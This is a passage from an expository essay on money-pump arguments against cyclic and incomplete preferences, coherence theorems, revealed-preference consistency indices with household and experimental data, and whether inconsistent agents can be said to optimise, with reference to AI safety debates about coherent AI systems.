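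Finally, the professor has to keep her circular preferences after they cost her money. She might notice the loss after the first round and drop one of the three preferences. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences, but replies that if she has to give up the cycle to escape the pump, then the argument against the cycle has succeeded. That is a fair reply if the aim is to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. But Step 2 is about losses, and if she revises her preferences after one round, she loses three dollars rather than her savings.

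### Looking ahead

Suppose the professor knows in advance which offers the dean will make. If she expects to accept them all, she should refuse the first, because otherwise she will end up with the contract she started with and three dollars less. According to Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the common response to money pumps is that an agent who foresees the exploitation will refuse to trade at all.

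She can do better by *backward induction*, predicting her last choice first and working back from there. At the third offer, she would hold the associate professorship and pay to exchange it for the full one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the full professorship after paying $3 in total, while refusing it would leave her with the assistant professorship after paying $1. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts only the first and pays $1 for a contract she prefers to her original one, so the dean has not exploited her.

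Foresight doesn't protect her against every series of offers. In another of the pumps that Gustafsson describes, the dean starts by asking for money to go away:

1. For $1, she can keep the full professorship, and the dean will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship for nothing.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant professorship for nothing, and then stop.

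At the last offer she would take the assistant professorship, since she prefers it to the full one. So at the second offer she is in effect choosing between the associate and the assistant professorship, and she would take the associate. The first choice is therefore between the full professorship minus a dollar and the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship even at that price, so she pays. She knew she could keep it for free by refusing all three offers, but she also knew that she wouldn't refuse them all.

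In an earlier pump of this kind, from Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), a trader keeps repeating offers that the agent has turned down. Predicting that she will pay requires assuming that she would choose sensibly, and expect to go on doing so, even after an irrational move. Someone who thinks that one blunder might lead to another has no reason to assume this. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids this assumption by using the pump above, in which accepting any offer ends the series. The prediction then requires only that she choose sensibly, and expect to, at points she can reach by sensible choices.

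The dean can charge her more by making other offers first. Before asking for a dollar, he could offer her the full professorship for $4, then the associate one for $3, then the assistant one for $2. By the same reasoning, she accepts the first offer and pays $4 for what she already had. Gustafsson extends the series until she pays over a million dollars. Unlike the one-dollar version, this requires her preferences among the contracts to stay the same however poor she becomes, which is hard to believe of anyone.

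### Ways of holding out

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a rule for people with cyclic preferences: where possible, they should avoid any option that might lead to an outcome they would not choose from all the possible outcomes. The professor would not choose the full professorship minus a dollar if she could have the full professorship for free, so she refuses to pay. Ahmed pointed out that people who follow the rule escape this pump even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson calls the point irrelevant to his subject, which is whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But it is highly relevant to step 2, which is only the claim that cyclic preferences lead to losses.

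Gustafsson also has a pump that defeats Ahmed's rule. Suppose the dean is about to draw her contract from a hat, with equal chances for all three. For $1, he will let her keep whichever contract he draws. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to exchange her contract for one she prefers, for $2. Whichever contract he draws, she will prefer one of the others and accept the exchange. Refusing therefore gives her an equal chance of each contract for $2, while paying now gives her the same chances for $1, so she pays now. Ahmed's rule doesn't prevent this, because both results open to her are worse than the free draw, which she could have had by refusing every offer.

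*Resolute choice*, proposed by the philosopher Edward McClennen, would protect her. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when she would later prefer to do something else. The professor resolves never to pay the dean for her own contract, and she refuses his later offers too, including the assistant professorship she would rather have. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of this as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves, but considers whether anyone can psychologically manage it a fundamental problem. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but Rabinowicz argued there that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, because rationality applies to each action separately. The pumps above depend on a similar principle, that only the options an agent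 can still reach should affect her choice.

She could also refuse to pay because the dean would have let her keep her contract anyway, and she counts having paid for nothing as a different and worse outcome than having the contract and a dollar less. Gustafsson objects that if people could divide up outcomes as finely as they liked, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it isn't in this case. But many people seem to hate paying for nothing, and the feeling protects them whether or not it is rational.

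An agent with cyclic preferences is exploitable if it makes each choice afresh, values the currency it trades in, and faces someone who controls the offers it receives. It need not be exploitable if it can commit to a plan.

### Options that someone cannot compare

Exploiting an agent with incomplete preferences takes a different scheme. A graduate has an offer from a law firm at $61,000 a year. She can't rank a job in an orchestra against the law job, whether the law job pays $61,000 or $60,000. Someone offers to swap the law job at $61,000 for the orchestra job, and then the orchestra job for the law job at $60,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with the same law job for $1,000 a year less.

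However, her preferences don't require her to make either swap. She might take the orchestra job and keep it, in which case the trader has swapped one good job for another and gained nothing.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, has proposed a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down, which removes even the possibility of loss. The graduate has given up the law job at $61,000, so she refuses the same job at $60,000 and stays with the orchestra. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the law job at $60,000 to the orchestra.

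Thornley showed that the policy never requires this, so long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she gave up A and now has to choose between B, which the policy forbids because it is worse than A, and C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. So everything she could get by giving up A was worse than A, and with foresight she would have kept it.

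Gustafsson rejects this kind of policy. Once she holds the orchestra job, the law job at $61,000 is gone, and he thinks that letting it affect her choice is like throwing good money after bad. In his view she should be careful at the first swap instead. None of the jobs she could end up with is better than the one she has, and one of them is worse, so she should refuse. That also stops the pump, but he then builds another one that uses her caution against her. She can accept any one of these offers, which ends the series, or refuse them all and make the final choice:

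1. the law job at $60,000
2. the law job at $59,000
3. the orchestra job at its present salary
4. a choice between her own law job at $61,000 and the orchestra job at $1,000 below its present salary

She can't compare the last two jobs, so she might choose either. To avoid ending up with the lower orchestra salary, she would accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer would then be between the law job at $59,000 and the orchestra job at full salary. She can't compare those either, so again she might choose either one. To avoid the risk of ending up with $59,000, she accepts $60,000 at the start. She could have kept $61,000 by refusing the offers and choosing her own job at the end.

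Thornley's policy protects her from this pump too. Once she has refused $60,000, she will not accept $59,000, and once she has refused the orchestra's full salary, she will not accept less. She ends up with either the orchestra job at full salary or her own law job at $61,000, and neither is worse than what she had. Her preferences don't settle a choice between options she can't compare, so it's hard to see what would be wrong with letting the options she has already turned down settle it. The resolute professor is in a more awkward position, since she has to refuse something she prefers.

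In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, though he doesn't argue the point. The post *Let's look for coherence theorems* drew other objections to the policy. A commenter imagined someone who turns down a first suitor, holds every later one to that standard, and ends up alone. If she can't compare being single with the marriages she might have had, she hasn't made herself worse off by her own preferences, but few people would call this a success. The policy protects people from sure losses but not from missed opportunities. The post's author added that it suits situations where the agent always holds something it can keep until the end, and that most situations aren't like that.

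### Whether there is a theorem

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that *coherence theorems* prove an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

Thornley examined the theorems cited to show that inconsistent agents are exploitable and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated only if it maximises expected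 utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they rest on premises that people can reject, such as the premise that options already turned down are irrelevant to later choices.

One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. Let $a(x,y)$ be the amount that an agent would pay to move from situation $x$ to situation $y$, with a negative number if it would demand payment. Suppose that no round trip ever costs the agent money overall. Then

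$$a(x,y) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ a(y,z) > 0 \quad\text{imply}\quad a(z,x) < 0,$$

because otherwise the trip from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back would cost something. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it only shows that an agent with cyclic preferences is exploitable. It assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which excludes gaps, and that the prices never change, which excludes changes of mind. The critic considered it unfair to expect an informal statement of a theorem to list every assumption. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made a serious error.

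*Let’s look for coherence theorems* states the general claim precisely and gives a counterexample. Someone has secretly fixed a whole number. A player can decline to play and get nothing, or name a number, losing if it is the secret one and winning otherwise. Declining is undominated, because any number the player could name might be the secret one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility under any assignment of probabilities. Let $g$ be the utility of winning and $\ell$ the disutility of losing, with zero for not playing. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to one, so some number $n$ has a probability $p_n$ smaller than $g/(g+\ell)$, and naming it gives

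$$(1-p_n)\,g - p_n\,\ell > 0.$$

A commenter replied that someone who turns down every bet they could lose, however good the odds, still seems to be doing something wrong. That may be so, but turning down the bets does not guarantee a loss. The example also needs infinitely many possible numbers. The author thought the claim holds for single-turn games, by the complete class theorem, but didn't know whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

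Bales reaches a similar conclusion from the axioms. He finds no exploitability argument in the literature for continuity, the axiom that small enough risks never outweigh everything else. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This may be foolish, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so there's no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson, too, claims only something close to a money pump for continuity. He does give a money pump for independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Anyone who rejects his pump for completeness can therefore also resist the one for independence.

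### Changing one's mind

Someone who switches between preferring a gym membership and preferring a pool membership ten times a year, and pays $1 to change each time, loses at most $10 a year, because she has no reason to pay again until she next changes her mind. Losses from a fixed cycle of preferences have no such limit. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* defines the victim of a money pump as someone who pays to get back to an earlier decision position, as the professor has done after three trades. The same preferences that led her to make the first trade will lead her to make it again each time the dean offers.

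The limit applies only to the number of payments, so each one can be large. Someone who moves to another country whenever they change their mind can lose thousands each time.

A trader can profit from her changes of mind without predicting them, by posting a price for swapping in either direction, as a currency exchange does. He will earn more if he can cause the changes, perhaps by praising the pool to gym members and the gym to pool members. If he changed her mind every day, she would pay him $365 a year. The limit of ten payments therefore holds only if nobody has found a way to influence her.

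Some changes in preference are easy to predict. Suppose the person in the earlier example of uneven discounting is due to receive $50 ten days from now. They would pay a trader $1 today to exchange it for $80 on the eleventh day, and on the tenth day they would pay another $1 to change back. They end up with the original $50, minus the $2 they paid. But their preference between any two such rewards reverses only once, so the trader needs a new pair of rewards to profit again.

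What happens between the trades determines whether paying after a change of mind is a loss. If the gym member pays to switch to the pool in March, swims until April and then pays to switch back, she has spent two dollars on a month of what she wanted at the time, which may have been worth more. Now suppose that she holds a ticket for a trip to the mountains in December, pays in March to swap it for a trip to the coast, and pays in April to swap it back. She gets nothing from the coast ticket in the meantime, so she ends up with her original ticket and two dollars less. This is worse than doing nothing by both her March and April standards. If she had learned something between the trades, such as a forecast of storms on the coast, the second payment might still have been the right decision.

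Gustafsson's money pumps don't apply to people whose preferences change, because he holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout. He uses this assumption against the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares an agent in a money pump to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each choose rationally both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson argues that the comparison fails because the two players want different things, whereas the professor wants the same things at every point and should be able to cooperate with herself. This reply doesn't work when preferences change, because the ticket holder in March and the ticket holder in April want different things, as two people might. Together they wasted two dollars, but it isn't obvious that either of them chose badly.

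The philosopher Isaac Levi went further. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) reports his view that only losses from choices made at a single time can count against an agent's attitudes, and that arguments from losses spread over time have no validity. Rabinowicz, who wrote the paper, disagrees. Levi's view seems too lenient in the ticket holder's case, since by either of her standards she would prefer not to have paid. But she doesn't need one permanent ranking of holidays to avoid the loss. She only needs to wait before swapping, if she can tell that she may change her mind again.

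### Whether to become coherent, and whether competition does it anyway

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has asked whether an agent with cyclic preferences has a reason, by its own standards, to get rid of them. The agent lost money through a series of trades, each of which it regarded as an improvement, so why should it give more weight to the loss than to the improvements? In one of her examples, someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to this person, it is worth one apple, but it is also worth two. Further exchanges make more and more things equally good. An agent that accepted all these equivalences would be indifferent between becoming more coherent and becoming less so.

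Grace admitted that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. They evidently don't accept every exchange that their other preferences imply. The professor, for instance, directly prefers her contract plus three dollars to the contract alone, and this preference isn't part of the circle. It gives her a reason to stop paying the dean, but not to drop any particular one of her three preferences among the contracts.

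Dropping one of these preferences would also have a drawback by the agent's present standards. Bales gives the example of an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. If it removes the cycle, the successor might prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse. The original has some reason to want a successor that nobody can exploit, but any coherent successor will lack at least one of the original's preferences.

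Levine (2026) argues in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle and end up poorer. Over time, he suggests, competition may therefore select for agents that are well modelled as maximising some objective. He is right to say only "may", because an agent that looks ahead can escape this simple money pump.

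Bales gives examples of organisations that survive despite being exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, so they can have cyclic preferences. Democracies replace their governments, and one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Both face serious competition. He suggests that either the losses are small in practice or voting has benefits that make up for them.

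Bales also argues that coherence gives less protection than it seems to. Cyclic preferences do an agent no harm unless somebody knows about them, has the relevant options to trade, and wants to take advantage. People who exploit others mostly use fraud, threats, economic power or better information, all of which also work on an expected-utility maximiser. Becoming coherent also takes effort that an agent could put into something more useful, such as learning to understand the stock market. Bales concludes that competitive pressure may push AI systems towards approximate coherence, especially where somebody is likely to exploit them, but he doubts that it will remove every exploitable preference.

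The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* asks why clear cases are so rare among people. It suggests that the conditions may be too hard to meet, that the gain on each trade may be too small, or that people recognise such schemes and refuse to take part. Gustafsson considers another suggestion, that competing exploiters would drive down the price, and answers that their victims would still lose money, but if a rival dean offered the same trades for a cent each, a full round would cost the professor three cents instead of three dollars. None of this undermines Gustafsson's argument, which requires only that a money pump be possible. The claim about competition, however, holds only if pumps are common and costly enough to affect who survives.

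## Measuring how far a person is from maximising a utility function

Step 2 of the irregularity objection is about whether inconsistent people can be exploited, not how much they would lose. A scheme that costs someone a few cents a year is hardly worth worrying about, unlike one that takes a fifth of their income. Economists have several measures of how inconsistent a person's purchases are, some of them expressed in money. If the sums are small, a defender of value learning can reply that a utility function describes people approximately and that the approximation costs them little.

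### What purchases reveal

Paul Samuelson started *revealed preference theory* in 1938, using only what people buy and at what prices. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have bought another for the same money or less reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she prefers the first, assuming she could have spent the difference on something she wanted.

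Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears in two different weeks:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |

In the first week she reveals that she prefers the apple-heavy basket to the pear-heavy one, and in the second week she reveals the opposite, so no utility function fits both purchases.

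With more than two purchases, the contradiction can run through a longer chain. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out all such chains. A series of purchases violates GARP if the shopper could have afforded the second basket when she bought the first, the third when she bought the second, and so on up to the last, and the first basket was strictly cheaper than the last one when she bought the last. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is an increasing utility function under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. This result is known as *Afriat's theorem*.

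The proof that GARP is enough constructs the function. For each purchase $t$, made at prices $p_t$, we look for a utility number $u_t$ for the basket $x_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value to the shopper of one more unit of money at the time. For every pair of purchases they have to satisfy

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t),$$

where $p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$ is how much more basket $s$ would have cost than the basket she bought. A basket that would have cost less must therefore have a lower utility. If such numbers exist, the lowest of the right-hand sides, taken over all her purchases, gives a utility for any basket whatever. Afriat showed that they exist exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. For the fruit shopper they would need $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible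 for positive numbers.

### Two indices

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who wastes a penny fails it just like one who wastes half her budget. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures how badly a shopper fails. We multiply what she spent on each purchase by a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and count another basket as affordable only if it cost no more than this reduced sum. The index is the highest $e$ at which her purchases don't contradict each other. The fruit shopper spent 10 each week when the other basket cost 8, so her purchases contradict each other as long as $10e > 8$, and her index is 0.8. Her purchases are consistent if we allow that she might waste a fifth of her budget without noticing.

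Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring the same failure by the amount of money that someone could extract from the shopper. Suppose an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from differences in price, starts with 4 apples and 2 pears:

| Week | He sells her | He receives | He buys at the market | He pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
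| 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 | 2 |

He finishes with the fruit he started with and a profit of 4. The *money pump index* divides this profit by everything she spent. For a cycle of $n$ purchases it is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k\cdot(x_k - x_{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k\cdot x_k}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_1,$$

which here is $4/20 = 0.2$.

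The fruit shopper pays the market price and gets the fruit she wanted. Unlike the professor with the three contracts, she never pays to get back what she already had. She could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for 16 instead of 20, but this is a loss only if she doesn't mind which basket she gets in which week.

An arbitrageur can make money from someone whose purchases fit a utility function. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) give the example of someone who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. An arbitrageur who traded against this person would lose 2 in the first period and gain 4 in the second. But the person might want more of both goods in the second period because of a holiday, and the purchases satisfy GARP because, at first-period prices, the larger basket would have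 cost more than the person spent. The money pumps that do reveal a contradiction are those in which the arbitrageur doesn't lose money in any period.

Lanier and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much such pumps can yield. For any well-behaved utility function measured in units of money, we can add up how much better the shopper could have done by that function's standards in each period without spending more than she did. The smallest total that any such function gives equals the most that an arbitrageur could collect from her without losing money in any period. For the fruit shopper, one function that gives this total rates the two baskets as equally good, so by its standards she overpaid by 2 each week. The theorem makes the reply to the objection precise, at least for purchases, because it shows that however inconsistent a shopper is, there is a utility function that she fails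 to maximise by only as much as someone could pump out of her.

Both indices put the fruit shopper's waste at a fifth, but they can also differ widely. Afriat's index measures how easily a cycle can be broken at its weakest point, whereas the money pump index adds up the whole loss. Echenique and colleagues describe a cycle of three purchases in which, on two occasions, the next basket in the cycle would have cost exactly what the shopper spent. On the third, it would have cost almost nothing. With one choice of numbers, it costs 1% of what she spent, and an arbitrageur could collect over 80% of her total spending. But the slightest cut in her budget breaks the two ties and therefore the cycle, so her score on Afriat's index is a perfect 1.

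### Households at the checkout

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of checkout records, starting in June 1991, for 494 households at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. They looked mainly at foods such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream, and combined each household's purchases into four-week periods so that stocking up during a sale would distort the results less. This gave 26 baskets per household. Since 26 baskets can form more than $10^{25}$ cycles, they checked only cycles of two, three or four baskets.

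They found that 396 of the 494 households violated GARP, and all but one of these did so with a simple pair of purchases like the fruit shopper's. Most violations were small. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. The 6% is the size of a typical contradiction, not the total a household would lose if someone exploited all its contradictions.

Some of the violations may reflect errors in the price data rather than inconsistent choices. The researchers knew the shelf prices, but not always what a household would have paid with coupons. When they allowed for pricing errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts, none of the violations was large enough to show that a household was inconsistent. The test is deliberately lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were large enough to rule out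 consistency.

A low index is weak evidence that these households were very nearly maximising a utility function, because a shopper with no preferences would usually have got a perfect score. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets among the goods at random, and on average only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. Anyone who spends a random share of a fixed budget on coffee will tend to buy less coffee when the price goes up, as a sensible shopper also tends to do. Echenique and colleagues consider random choice a poor benchmark for irrationality, since there are many ways to be irrational and no obvious reason to test against this one. That may be right, but it doesn't make a low index better evidence that a household was pursuing anything in particular.

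Other purchase records make even weaker tests, which almost everyone passes. If a family's income doubles while prices barely change, it can afford everything it could afford before. Its purchases before and after the rise cannot contradict each other, whatever it buys, as long as it spends its whole budget both times.

The index can also rise when a person's tastes change. Someone who follows one utility function in some months and another in other months will contradict herself if prices move in the right direction, and the money pump cost grows with the difference between what the two functions would have her buy. Echenique and colleagues looked for this in ice cream purchases. If tastes changed with the seasons, contradictions should be larger between summer and winter than between two cooler seasons. They were smaller, averaging 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter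 and spring. But shops tend to lower grocery prices when demand peaks, and buying more ice cream when it is cheap looks consistent whether or not tastes have changed, so the figures are only weak evidence that the households' tastes were stable.

Even a demanding test of grocery purchases would reveal little about people's values. A couple can buy coffee and cereal with perfect consistency and still have no settled view on whether to have children or how to care for an elderly parent. Such choices don't have quantities or unit prices, and most people make them only a few times, so nobody could calculate either index from them.

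### A harder test

An experimenter can choose budgets so that inconsistent choices are easy to make. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) did this on a large scale in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts, X and Y, 25 times. Each time, the computer set how many points they had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in the account that paid out.

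Choi and colleagues found that Afriat's index averaged 0.881 in the Dutch panel, which means the average participant's budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. The average was higher, at 0.954, in an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though those participants made 50 choices and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves. In the Dutch panel, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger people.

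More consistent participants were also richer. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. The main estimate comes from 517 households and has a wide margin of error, and it can't show that consistency makes people richer. But since wealth results from many decisions, the link is some evidence that the index measures a trait people also have when making decisions outside the study.

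A person can score highly and still choose badly. A participant who put every point into account X, regardless of the terms, would get a perfect 1, because a utility function that counts only the points in X fits these choices. Yet whenever the terms offered more points in Y than in X, the same participant could have had more points at the same odds by choosing Y. In the experiment, 29 people almost always put everything into one account. To catch choices like these, Choi and colleagues combined each person's 25 choices with their mirror images, in which the accounts were swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, a sensible chooser should be indifferent to the swap and so remain consistent. On the combined choices, the average score fell to 0.733. Choi and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions.

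### Real pumps and real markets

The arbitrageur in all these calculations is imaginary, but Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put real people through a money pump. They used preference reversals between safe bets and long shots, like those that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that whenever participants' choices and prices disagreed, the experimenters made them carry out a cycle of trades that lost them money. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did so with new bets too. Because the trades were compulsory, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have made them voluntarily.

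Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over even to imaginary bets whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had a similar effect, so participants didn't have to lose any money.

Being pumped gives people a reason to remove the contradiction, but there is more than one way to do it. In the grizzly bear experiment, people mainly lowered their prices for the long shots, though choosing the long shots more often would have worked just as well. Cherry and Shogren also found that people later put lower values on unlikely prizes in other settings, where no contradiction was involved. An AI system that learned people's utility functions before and after such a session would probably get different results. The second would be more consistent, but this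 alone wouldn't make it a more accurate account of what they wanted.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday life from these experiments. Outside the laboratory, people seldom meet an open money pump except in a confidence trick, and they protect themselves with simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep. In their own experiment, the researchers let people trade repeatedly in markets without a money pump. As people gained experience, the gap between their buying and selling prices for the same thing shrank, but preference reversals persisted.

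They also warn that some of the consistency people show in repeated markets may come from the market itself. Participants tend to move their valuations towards the prices they have just seen, even when those prices contain no information about what the goods are worth to them. People with vague preferences could therefore give consistent valuations, and agree with each other, only because they had all seen the same prices.

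Markets may protect inconsistent people without making them more consistent. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2007 that competition prevents sellers from exploiting consumers in this way. It might protect the fruit shopper by driving down the price of each basket. A lone arbitrageur buys each basket for 8 and sells it to her for 10. If a second arbitrageur offers it for 9, the first has to go lower, and the price keeps falling until it approaches 8. She then gets both baskets for about 16, which is what she would have paid had she planned ahead, but her preferences are still inconsistent. This protection requires several arbitrageurs who know about the opportunity, and she has to notice who is cheapest. A single company that knew her habits better than anyone else could keep the full profit of 4.

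### A bound for forecasters

In forecasting, there is an exact limit on the loss that one kind of inconsistency can cause. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasters, mainly machine-learning models, whose present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts they expect to give after seeing more data. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Sunday at 60%. She will get new data on Saturday, and the average of the forecasts she expects to give then is only 50%.

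A bookmaker can turn this gap into a certain profit. At a stake of 1, he makes three trades with her, each at a price she considers fair:

1. Today he sells her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains on Sunday, for 0.60.
2. Today he also buys her promise to pay him, on Saturday, an amount equal to whatever probability of rain she then gives. Her average expectation is 0.50, so that is the price.
3. On Saturday he buys from her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains on Sunday, at her new probability.

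On Saturday she pays out on her promise and receives the same amount for the second ticket. On Sunday the two tickets cancel out. She loses 0.10 whatever she forecast on Saturday and whatever the weather.

The size of the gap is the *total variation distance* $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event, which is 0.1 here. Reason and colleagues proved that the most anyone can take from her as a sure loss is

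$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

of her wealth, or about 9% when $D$ is 0.1. The proof relies on a rule about solvency. At every moment her wealth has to cover the most she might have to pay on everything she has sold, and she can't count on winnings from tickets she holds. With a starting wealth of 1 and a stake of $\alpha$, she has $1 - 0.1\alpha$ left after today's trades and might owe $\alpha$, so the stake can be at most $1/1.1$. This makes the loss $0.1/1.1$. No cleverer set of trades does better. Since she regards every trade as fair, the bookmaker can profit only from the gap between her two forecasts, so a sure loss $L$ is at most $D$ times the spread between the best and worst results of the bets she makes today. Solvency limits this spread to $1 - L$, and $L \le D(1-L)$ rearranges to the formula.

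The bound assumes that she will trade any amount the rule permits at prices she considers fair. It covers only one forecast and one round of new data, so if she stays inconsistent, a bookmaker can profit from her again the following week. The bound also doesn't measure accuracy. A forecaster in a desert who always gives rain a 50% chance has a gap of zero.

For critics of utility functions, the main limitation is that the bound applies to beliefs about what will happen, not preferences about what should happen. If the gap between two forecasts is small, the loss on each round of bets is also small. But the professor with the three contracts could make flawless forecasts, and the dean could still charge her for another round.

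## When it makes sense to say that an inconsistent agent is optimising

A weak chess player stakes $5 on every game at his club. He brings his queen out early, rarely notices attacks along long diagonals, and falls for the same trap week after week, so anyone who has watched him play can take his money. He is still plainly trying to win. He captures undefended pieces, groans when he realises he has fallen for the trap, and plays a different move if a friend warns him in time.

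Step 3 of the irregularity objection can be read as claiming that an exploitable agent isn't pursuing anything, and the chess player seems to be a counterexample. A defender of the objection can answer that the player's preferences are consistent and he only lacks skill. He would rather win than lose, and he accepts the bets because he misjudges his chances. But he could also have circular preferences because he is confused about how to win, and still want to win. Suppose he would rather have a bishop than a knight, a knight than three pawns, and three pawns than a bishop. Over an evening he makes all three exchanges in different games, and accepts a slightly worse position each time to do so.

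The chess example works because the rules define winning, so we know what the player is after and can recognise his blunders. No such rules define success for the eater with circular tastes. If she wants curry, pasta and soup as means to something else, such as pleasure or health, her circular preferences could be a mistake like his. If she wants each meal for its own sake, it is much less clear what she could be pursuing when she chooses among them.

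### A utility function for any behaviour

One could say that she is maximising a utility function, just an odd one. Rohin Shah has argued that such a function is always available. He was criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. Let $h$ be the complete history so far, including everything the agent has observed and done, and let $a$ be a possible next action. Then define

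$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so its behaviour maximises $U$. The eater gets the maximum score for paying three pennies and ending up with the original curry. There is also such a function for a robot that only twitches. Shah concluded that we can't infer that something has goals just because we can describe it as maximising expected utility.

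This trick weakens the irregularity objection as much as the reply. If every difference in history makes a different outcome, the eater never faced the same meal twice, so her preferences are not circular and she did not waste her pennies. Both arguments therefore need some limit on which differences between outcomes count.

The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines one natural limit, treating outcomes as snapshots of the world at a single moment. Its example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only snapshots count, she has paid $150 to end up where she started, but she may like travelling in a circle, which is a reason for the trip if whole histories count.

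Snapshots rule out some reasonable aims. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether that happened. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't settle for playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. The traveller doesn't return to the same snapshot either, because she is older, remembers the trip, and may be sunburnt. We call her inconsistent only because we count which city she is in and ignore these other changes. The post's author pointed out that no coherence theorem requires us to do this. He later lost confidence in the two definitions, but not in the broad argument.

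### Broome's holidaymaker

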